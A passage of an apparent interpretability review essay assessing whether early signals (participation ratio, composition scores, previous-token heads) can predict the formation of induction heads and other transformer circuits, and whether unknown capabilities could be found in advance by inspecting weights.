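*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) examined when learning one part of a repeated sequence starts to affect the model's predictions on another part. The public checkpoints of Pythia 14M were too far apart to show this, so the researchers retrained the model and saved it every 100 steps. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence between repeated sequences did, so this signal follows the formation of the heads.

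### A spectral signal in larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for early signals in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B was trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B on 3 trillion and OLMoE on 5 trillion. Xu reports using ten checkpoints of each, though the paper's limitations section gives eight for OLMoE.

For each checkpoint, Xu used 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens in which a pair A B appears and A later returns. Xu recorded every head's output at the second A and calculated its *participation ratio* (PR), the effective number of directions in which the output varies between sequences:

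$$\text{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the output's total squared size in direction $i$. If every output lies along one direction, PR is 1. If the outputs spread equally over 20 directions, it is 20, and a split of 90% and 10% between two directions gives 1.4. A working induction head should have a high PR, because it copies a different B in each sequence.

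Xu also measured *selectivity*, the head's attention to B divided by its average attention to other positions. A head counts as an induction head when its selectivity reaches 50.

By this test, Xu could identify about two thirds of the final induction heads after only 0.3% to 2% of training. The test detects the finished attention pattern, so even these early identifications don't come before the behaviour. The percentages also depend on very few heads. Pythia and OLMo each ended with three induction heads, so two thirds means two heads. All three were identifiable only at 80 billion tokens in Pythia and at the last checkpoint in OLMo.

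The possible precursor is PR, which Xu describes as raised "at or before" the point where a head passes the selectivity test. The main example is head 4.4 in Pythia 1B:

| Tokens (billions) | PR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

PR jumped at 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity first exceeded 50 at 6.3 billion, so Xu puts the lead at about twelvefold. But there is no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, and the head's selectivity could have passed 50 at any time in that gap. Xu separately found that some head in Pythia 1B already had a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If this was head 4.4, the lead was at most fourfold. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also found induction heads emerging around step 1,000 in all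 seven Pythia models it examined.

The early rise also probably had nothing to do with induction. At 0.54 billion tokens, head 4.4 gave B only a fifth as much attention as it gave other positions on average, so something else must have made its outputs so varied. By the next checkpoint, PR had fallen by half, so a researcher watching at the time would have had little reason to expect an induction head.

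OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, when at least five of its heads already passed the induction test, so no public data can show whether PR rose earlier in those heads. For previous-token heads, PR rose at the same checkpoint as their attention pattern in all three models, with no lead. Xu reports a lead of one or two checkpoints for induction heads, but the checkpoints are so far apart that this could be a long time or almost none.

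Selectivity is an internal measurement, so Xu compares one internal signal with another. The results don't show that PR rises before the loss falls on repeated tokens. Accuracy on these sequences is only about 4–5% even at the end of training, so it is also a poor guide to when the behaviour begins.

Xu acknowledges that PR is not specific to induction. When Xu ranked heads by their PR over all of training, heads from the first two layers and *attention sinks*, which mostly attend to the first token, ranked above the induction heads. Xu also measured PR on sequences built to test induction, so this wasn't a search for unknown abilities. A fairer test would flag every head whose PR rises early, without using later checkpoints, and then count how many become induction heads.

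Like Li's paper, this is a single-author preprint, and it covers one training run per model. PR may be a useful sign that a head has started to specialise, but the evidence that it predicts induction is weak.

### Heads that change roles

Xu's result on what happens after the heads form is stronger, and it matters to anyone monitoring a model. Xu listed the heads that passed the induction test at the first checkpoint where any did, then compared them with the heads that passed at the end. The overlap (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. For example, two lists of two heads that share one head have an overlap of 0.33.

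In OLMo, more heads developed the pattern and none lost it. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads lost it. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the two leading heads fell from 165 to 3 (head 7.15) and from 156 to 1 (head 6.1), while that of head 9.8 rose from 25 to 165.

Xu tested whether the heads that lost the pattern still mattered by removing them and measuring accuracy on the synthetic sequences. In Pythia, these heads had become attention sinks. Removing them when the circuit first formed cut accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no real difference.

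OLMoE's head 6.1 had instead become a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token. Removing it at the end still cut accuracy by 3.1 points, although it no longer showed the induction pattern. Removing another duplicate-token head, 3.15, which had never shown the pattern, cut accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

Xu interprets this as evidence that detecting duplicates is a step in the induction mechanism. That is true of the pointer-arithmetic route in GPT-2, but not of the standard circuit, where the induction head finds the match by itself. OLMoE also uses rotary position encoding, which makes pointer arithmetic harder. The heads do contribute something, but it isn't clear what.

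A researcher who chose a fixed list of heads when the circuit formed could therefore draw the wrong conclusion later. In OLMoE, the leading heads' readings would collapse while the model kept the ability, and the researcher would miss the heads that took over. Tracing the final heads backwards can also mislead, because it leaves out every head that stopped doing the job earlier.

A better approach is to test every head again at each checkpoint. This is feasible because Pythia 1B has 128 heads and the other two models have 256 each. The same threshold probably works at every checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, when Xu measured selectivity for random positions instead of B, 99% of the values stayed below about 2 at all five checkpoints tested. But even a full search for the induction pattern would miss the duplicate-token heads, so the researcher would still need to remove heads or measure the behaviour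 directly.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that the function vector heads that develop from induction heads in the Pythia models appear only around training step 16,000. A head can therefore be an early sign of one ability and later contribute to another.

### The signals compared

Unless the table states otherwise, each lead is over the first rise in prefix matching.

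| Signal | Lead | Knowledge required | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | slight, over accuracy | the pattern to test | untested |
| Previous-token attention | about 2,000 steps in a two-layer model; unclear in Pythia | why this attention matters | known: it also helps to predict common sequences |
| Direction-sensitive weights of previous-token heads | none | which heads to look for | known: the future head ranked near the bottom |
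| Key composition | at least 2,000 steps in a two-layer model; none visible in Pythia | which pair to follow | known: other pairs compose for other purposes |
| Restricted and excluded loss | change before test accuracy jumps (modular addition only) | the finished algorithm | untested |
| LLC of the whole model | about 2,000 steps | none to detect a change, a full analysis to interpret it | known: it can fall without a new ability |
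| LLC of single heads | not established | the full training history | untested |
| Susceptibility to induction patterns | perhaps 6,500 steps | the pattern to test | untested |
| Influence between repeated sequences | none: it follows the induction score | the pattern to test | untested |
| Participation ratio | one or two widely spaced checkpoints, over selectivity | sequences that test induction | known: it is also high in attention sinks and early-layer heads |

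## Whether the case shows that unknown compositions can be found in advance

Most of these signals are useful only to someone who already knows what an induction head is. The larger hope is that researchers could inspect a model and find an ability that nobody has described. The argument from induction heads to this hope runs roughly as follows:

1. Continuing repeated patterns requires two parts that work together.
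2. Researchers can recognise the parts before the ability works.
3. They can read the connection between the parts from the weights.
4. Transformers build other capabilities in the same way.

It would follow that researchers can find other capabilities early by inspecting a model's parts and connections.

The claim that induction needs a composition holds up well for standard transformers, although it is exactly true only in some senses that each head lacks the ability alone. The other premises are weaker, and the argument leaves out the step of working out what two connected parts do together once they have been found.

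### Recognising the parts

Previous-token heads also help to predict common sequences, so finding one is only weak evidence that a model will develop induction. It is also a poor guide to when induction will develop, because the ability still appeared suddenly when Singh and colleagues clamped previous-token attention from the start of training.

The same part can even belong to a different ability. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with two attention layers on lists of items and labels. Each of three tasks had its own assignment of labels to items. The model saw four labelled items from one task and then had to label an item that was not among them. It could not copy the answer, so it had to infer the task from the examples and recall the item's label under that task.

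In the trained model, a first-layer head copied each item to its label's position, as a previous-token head does in the induction circuit. The second layer then used the combined pairs to work out the task. When the researchers used a single task and always included the queried item in the list, the same architecture formed an ordinary induction circuit. Someone who found only the first-layer head could not have known which of the two abilities it would support.

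The later head is even harder to recognise early. It has no distinctive attention pattern until the earlier head gives it something to match against, and even a head with the finished pattern may not perform induction. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the token that induction would pick but lower its logit. They report that they could not explain these heads.

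### Reading the connection

Researchers can clearly see the connection between the two heads in the matrices of a finished induction circuit, at least in small models. But they have mostly known what to look for, and they would also have to see the connection before the ability appears in order to anticipate it.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, measured the connection throughout training in a transformer with two layers and one head in each, so there was only one pair to follow. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared in it twice among random ones. At each step, they multiplied the second head's QK circuit by the first head's OV circuit and calculated how far the diagonal of the product stood out:

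$$z = \frac{\text{average diagonal entry} - \text{average of all entries}}{\text{standard deviation of all entries}}$$

A high $z$ means the second head matches each vector with itself. Another measure compares the ten strongest directions that the first head writes with the ten strongest that the second head reads, and gives how closely the best-matching directions in the two sets line up.

Both measures stayed near their random starting values until about step 2,000, then rose suddenly just as the model learned to copy. The connection was clearly visible in the weights, but only when the ability appeared. The diagonal measure also requires knowing what to look for, since it tests specifically for matching identical tokens. The measure of shared directions assumes much less, but it would be high for any two heads that communicate.

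Another result from Song and colleagues suggests a way to search that depends less on already knowing the answer. In GPT-2 and several larger language models, they used attention patterns to select an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads. When they swapped QK circuits among the induction heads, the model's probability of copying correctly fell only mildly, but it fell much further when the replacements came from other heads. The OV circuits of the previous-token heads were interchangeable in the same way.

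This suggests that all these heads communicate through one shared subspace of the residual stream. The researchers estimated the subspace from the induction heads' QK circuits, using 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the stream's dimensions in the other models. They then edited a quarter of all attention heads. Copying accuracy fell heavily when the edit stopped these heads from using the subspace to decide where to attend, but only a little when it let them use nothing else.

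If other abilities also have shared subspaces, a researcher could look for small subspaces that many heads write to and many later heads read from, without a task in mind. A group of nine heads and a group of seven can form up to 63 pairs with much the same connection, which should stand out more than a single pair. But Song and colleagues found their subspace by starting from heads they had already identified, in models that could already copy. A blind search would also find subspaces that carry common information, such as a token's position, used for many unrelated purposes.

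### Working out what the connected parts do

Even a well-understood circuit can do more than the test that defines it. The largest model of Olsson and colleagues contains the heads mentioned earlier that help with translation and with labelling lines of text. The researchers compared their scores on repeated random tokens with those of a head that simply copies:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
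|---|---|---|
| literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The pattern-matching head scores higher on prefix matching than the head chosen to illustrate literal copying. Nobody could tell from this score that the first head also sorts lines by type.

This head puts 65% of its attention on lines of the right type, compared with about 25% if it spread its attention evenly across the four types. At "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which only shares a word with it.

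The translation head's output doesn't always raise the logit of the right word directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process this output further, so the ability may require more than the two heads of the induction circuit.

They offer two explanations for why heads that copy random tokens also do these things. The heads may follow a general rule of finding something similar and continuing in the same way. Literal copying would then be the special case where the match is exact. Or the heads may always do the same matching, while earlier layers supply more abstract material to match. If an earlier layer represents an English word and its French equivalent in nearly the same way, a head that matches similar representations will pair them.

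If the second explanation is right, abilities are harder to predict from a pair of heads. The pair could acquire a new ability with no change in its own weights, because a lower layer had learned a new representation. Someone who had correctly described both heads and their connection would still miss the ability to translate.

### Whether other capabilities are built alike

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, reverse-engineered a transformer that applies rules to symbols. Each prompt gives the colours of some symbols, such as A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and an example of what a function does, such as A S D = pink red, where S swaps the two symbols. If the question is then B S A, the answer is "red blue".

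The circuit finds the first colour like this:

1. In the definitions, A attends to the A in the question and picks up the information that it stands third there.
2. "Red" attends to A, its symbol, and picks up the same information.
3. In the example, "pink" attends to D and picks up the information that D stands third on the left-hand side.
4. The output position attends to "pink", the first colour of the example's result, and picks up "third".
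5. The output head looks for a colour marked "third" in the question, finds "red" and writes it.

The last step is a match followed by a copy, as in induction. Chains of earlier heads prepare both the query and the key. The circuit is bigger than the induction circuit, with six named roles and spare heads for several of them, but it contains the same kinds of operation.

This is encouraging for the claim that other capabilities are built in a similar way, but how the researchers found the circuit is less encouraging. Tang and colleagues started from the correct answers, identified the head that contributed most to them, and worked backwards with ablations. They note that such work still takes extensive human effort to form and test hypotheses. They also designed the task themselves, and their model had only two layers in each of its two halves.

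Other abilities develop through a series of circuits. In the three-task experiment of Minegishi and colleagues, accuracy rose in three steps:

- At 30–40%, both layers attended only to the queried item, so the model could do little more than guess between the three tasks.
- At about 75%, the first layer also attended to the labels in the context, but ignored which item each one belonged to.
- At 100%, the first layer joined each label to its item, and the second layer attended to the joined pairs.

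It may seem odd that labels help without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simpler version that has two tasks, $K$ items and a different label for each item. The queried item then has two possible labels, one from each task. The right one can't appear in the context, because within a task it belongs only to the queried item. If one of the two candidates does appear, the answer must be the other. The four labels in the context are drawn from the $K-1$ that belong to other items, so the wrong candidate is among them with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise the model guesses, which gives an expected accuracy of

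$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

This is 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Models restricted to this circuit matched the predictions almost exactly.

The intermediate circuit measurably helps the model, but a different circuit replaces it by the end of training. Someone who found it halfway through training could describe it correctly and still have no reason to expect the circuit that replaces it. The sequence also depends on the data. With 128 or more classes of items, attending to the labels alone helps so little that the model went straight from the first circuit to the last.

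With two heads in each layer instead of one, accuracy rose much more smoothly, because the heads developed different circuits in parallel. One head still went through the label-only pattern at around step 30,000, without a matching jump in accuracy. The researchers relied on earlier measures to recognise this internal change, which was not visible in the outputs. They had designed those measures after studying the single-head model, where the stages were easy to see.

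They also looked for the final circuit in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, using prompts with two labelled film reviews. Attention from labels back to their reviews was strongest in early layers, while attention from the query to the labels was stronger in later ones. This is the expected order, but the figures are averages over all heads in each layer, and many mechanisms could produce them.

### Induction heads that become something else

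It can be just as hard to foresee a circuit's later role. Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* studied 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and compared their induction heads with their function vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt demonstrates.

Each head's function vector score was found by averaging its output over many prompts for the same task, then inserting this average into prompts where the example answers had been shuffled. The more this helped the model answer correctly, the higher the score. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on this score included none of the top 2% on induction. In the others, the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. Still, the typical function vector head ranked higher on induction than about 90% of all heads.

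Training history explains part of this relationship. In the Pythia models, many heads that became function vector heads started out with induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their function vector scores rose. The researchers saw no heads make the opposite change.

They suggest two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone, which training replaces in some heads with a mechanism that works better. Or these heads may combine induction with another mechanism, which spreads their attention over more positions and lowers their induction scores. The first explanation doesn't account for the function vector heads that never showed induction. The second is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which removing function vector heads with low induction scores still seriously damaged few-shot learning.

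An inspector at step 1,000 would have seen a set of similar induction heads. The other role appeared only around step 16,000, and the induction score did not predict which heads would take it on. The change was gradual, so a monitor built to catch sudden jumps might have missed it.

Few known circuits are as small as the standard induction circuit, and the exceptions mostly come from models built to be understood. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow.

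### Three situations

"Finding a composition in advance" can mean different things, depending on what is missing:

- *An unlearned connection*: the parts are present, but training has not yet connected them.
- *New inputs*: training has connected the parts, but the model has never met these particular inputs together.
- *A late connection*: the parts are present in a finished model, and only a new prompt or slight further training brings them together.

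The formation of induction heads gives mixed evidence on whether a connection between heads can be found before the ability it produces appears. In one small model, the two heads began to compose well before induction emerged, but in others the connection and the behaviour arrived together. Before the connection is in the weights, an inspector can only estimate whether training will create it.

Whether a composition forms depends on the training data as well as the parts. Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments in their training sequences from a fixed pool. With a pool of 1,000, the model learned to copy. With fewer than about 740, it failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, and if the pool was small enough, it memorised the segments instead. The architecture was the same, so someone inspecting only an early checkpoint would not have known the pool size, which decided the outcome.

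Singh and colleagues point out that each subcircuit learns much faster when the others are clamped, meaning fixed to their correct outputs. By training the subcircuits separately in this way, a developer might learn how a change in the data will affect the full circuit before that circuit forms. But clamping a part requires knowing its correct output, so the method applies only to circuits that someone has already worked out.

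### New inputs for a connection that exists

The evidence is much better here. Models with induction heads continue a random sequence of tokens when it repeats, even though they have probably never seen many of its token pairs side by side.

Singh and colleagues tested the two halves of the operation separately. To test matching, they trained the model on images from 50 classes and tested it on images from 100 others. To test copying, they trained it on 16 of the 20 ordered pairs that five labels can form and tested it on the other four. The model did well on both tests. The new images were not entirely new to the system, though, because a separate network trained on a large set of photographs had first converted every image into a vector.

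Song and colleagues tested their models on sequences that differed from the training data in two ways. Some tokens were much more common than others in training, but all were equally common in the test. The repeated segments had at most 19 tokens in training and 25 in the test. The two-layer model handled the new sequences once it had learned the rule. A one-layer model learned which tokens were common, which helped a little on sequences like those in training and not at all on the new ones.

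The transformer that Tang and colleagues studied also answered 98% of 2,000 new episodes correctly. Its training had included some of the same symbols and functions, but never the same full combination.

Inspection has an advantage over testing here. A model that has memorised a small pool of segments can do as well on familiar sequences as one that has learned to copy, but Song and colleagues found that the two models have very different attention patterns. Inspecting the weights can also cover cases that a test would only sample. For a vocabulary of 64 tokens, a researcher can check whether each token matches itself better than any other. If all of them do, and the first head reliably attends to the previous token, there is good reason to expect the circuit to find the right position for pairs that were absent from training.

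In this way, the inspector predicts how far a known operation extends. This is useful because a model might apply a known operation in an unfamiliar and harmful setting, but the inspector hasn't discovered an unknown composition.

### Parts that become connected in a finished model

Connections that form after developers have finished testing a model matter a great deal for safety, because they could give it a new ability. Olsson and colleagues note that in-context learning lets a model's behaviour change during use without further training, possibly in unwanted ways. But we can learn almost nothing about such late connections from how induction heads form, because training connects those heads over many updates.

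A prompt can change which existing routes carry information, by changing what the heads attend to, but it can't change the weights. In principle, the weights of a trained model therefore already contain every route that a prompt could use. But there are far too many routes to examine, and MLPs make most of them hard to describe.

The nearest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who tested language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on prompts whose examples used arbitrary symbols for the categories "sport", "plant" and "animal". The models had almost certainly never seen the symbols used this way, but they often worked out the meanings from the examples. Removing the 50 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads. With the ordinary category names, removing the induction heads made little difference.

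The new prompt may have made the model combine its knowledge of sports and plants with its ability to copy, which it doesn't need to do when the names are familiar. However, the result may only show an existing connection working on new inputs, since the induction circuit was already complete and ordinary text often introduces new names for things.

It is also uncertain which heads are responsible. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads affects few-shot learning little more than removing random heads does, provided the strongest function vector heads stay in place. Song and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of head, so some of the damage they measured may have come from removing heads that do both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt did not test prompts with arbitrary symbols, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

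Song and colleagues also tested models on school mathematics problems, with ten worked solutions in each prompt. In one version, symbols such as "@%" replaced the names of people and things.

| Model | Problems | Nothing removed | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | ordinary | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B | with symbols | 87% | 10% | 76% |
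| Llama 3 70B | ordinary | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | with symbols | 96% | 51% | 94% |

Here, performance on ordinary problems also fell, so the dependence isn't limited to new combinations. A likely reason is that a worked solution reuses its own intermediate results, which requires copying.

Yin and Steinhardt gave models examples with shuffled answers and added the function vector for the task to the residual stream about a third of the way through each model. In most of the models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to the shuffling. A trained model can therefore have everything it needs for a task except a signal indicating which task to do. But they took the vector from the same model doing the same task, so they activated a known ability and did not uncover a new one.

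There is even less evidence about slight further training. The closest experiment is the one described earlier, in which Singh and colleagues trained a new second layer on top of a frozen, finished first layer. It suggests that a model can learn an ability sooner when some of the parts are already in place, but that how much sooner depends on details a list of parts would leave out, such as the starting weights. However, training a whole new layer is very different from making a few updates to a finished model.

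None of these experiments shows researchers predicting an ability from a finished model's weights before a prompt or a little more training brought it out.

### An inspector just before the jump

Suppose an inspector receives one checkpoint of a two-layer attention-only language model, saved shortly before its induction heads form. The inspector understands transformers and can run the model on any text, but has never heard of induction and has no later checkpoints to compare it with.

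Running the model would show that one first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token, and the head's OV circuit would show that it passes on that token's identity. The inspector could be confident of both. Composition scores might then show that a few second-layer heads read this information into their keys, but pairs of heads that will never take part in induction would also have raised scores.

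The inspector could next multiply out the matrices for one of these pairs and see which tokens match. If the diagonal entries are slightly higher than the rest, the second head attends slightly more to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. If its OV circuit also copies, all the parts of an induction head are present. A careful inspector could then report that if this connection grows stronger, the head will attend to whatever followed the current token last time and make the model more likely to repeat it.

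That would be a real prediction of an ability from its parts. But the inspector could not conclude from the evidence that the connection will grow, or predict when it will grow or how much of the model's behaviour it will affect. Nor could the inspector foresee that some of these heads might later represent tasks, or help to translate in a larger model. If the diagonal did not yet stand out, even the conditional report would be only one of many possible guesses.

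The inspector might improve the guess by multiplying the connection's term in the attention score by a large number and running the altered model on ordinary text. This would show what the connection would do at full strength, without having to guess the task first. In the earlier worked example, with both heads at a tenth of their strength, multiplying by 100 would raise attention on the right token from 0.26 to 0.98. But it would also magnify the noise in half-trained weights, which could make many meaningless connections look important.

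An inspector who also had the training data could continue training a copy of the model and see what it learned. This is hard to improve on as a way to predict an ability that ordinary training will produce. Any advantage of inspection would have to come in cases where further training is too expensive or dangerous, or where nobody knows which behaviour to test for.

A fair trial would use many checkpoints from before the jump and include models that never make the jump, such as those that Song and colleagues trained on too few repeated segments. The inspectors would not know which models were which and would have to write down what each one was about to learn before anyone trained it further. To test the search for unknown abilities, they would also have to do this for tasks whose circuits nobody had yet described.
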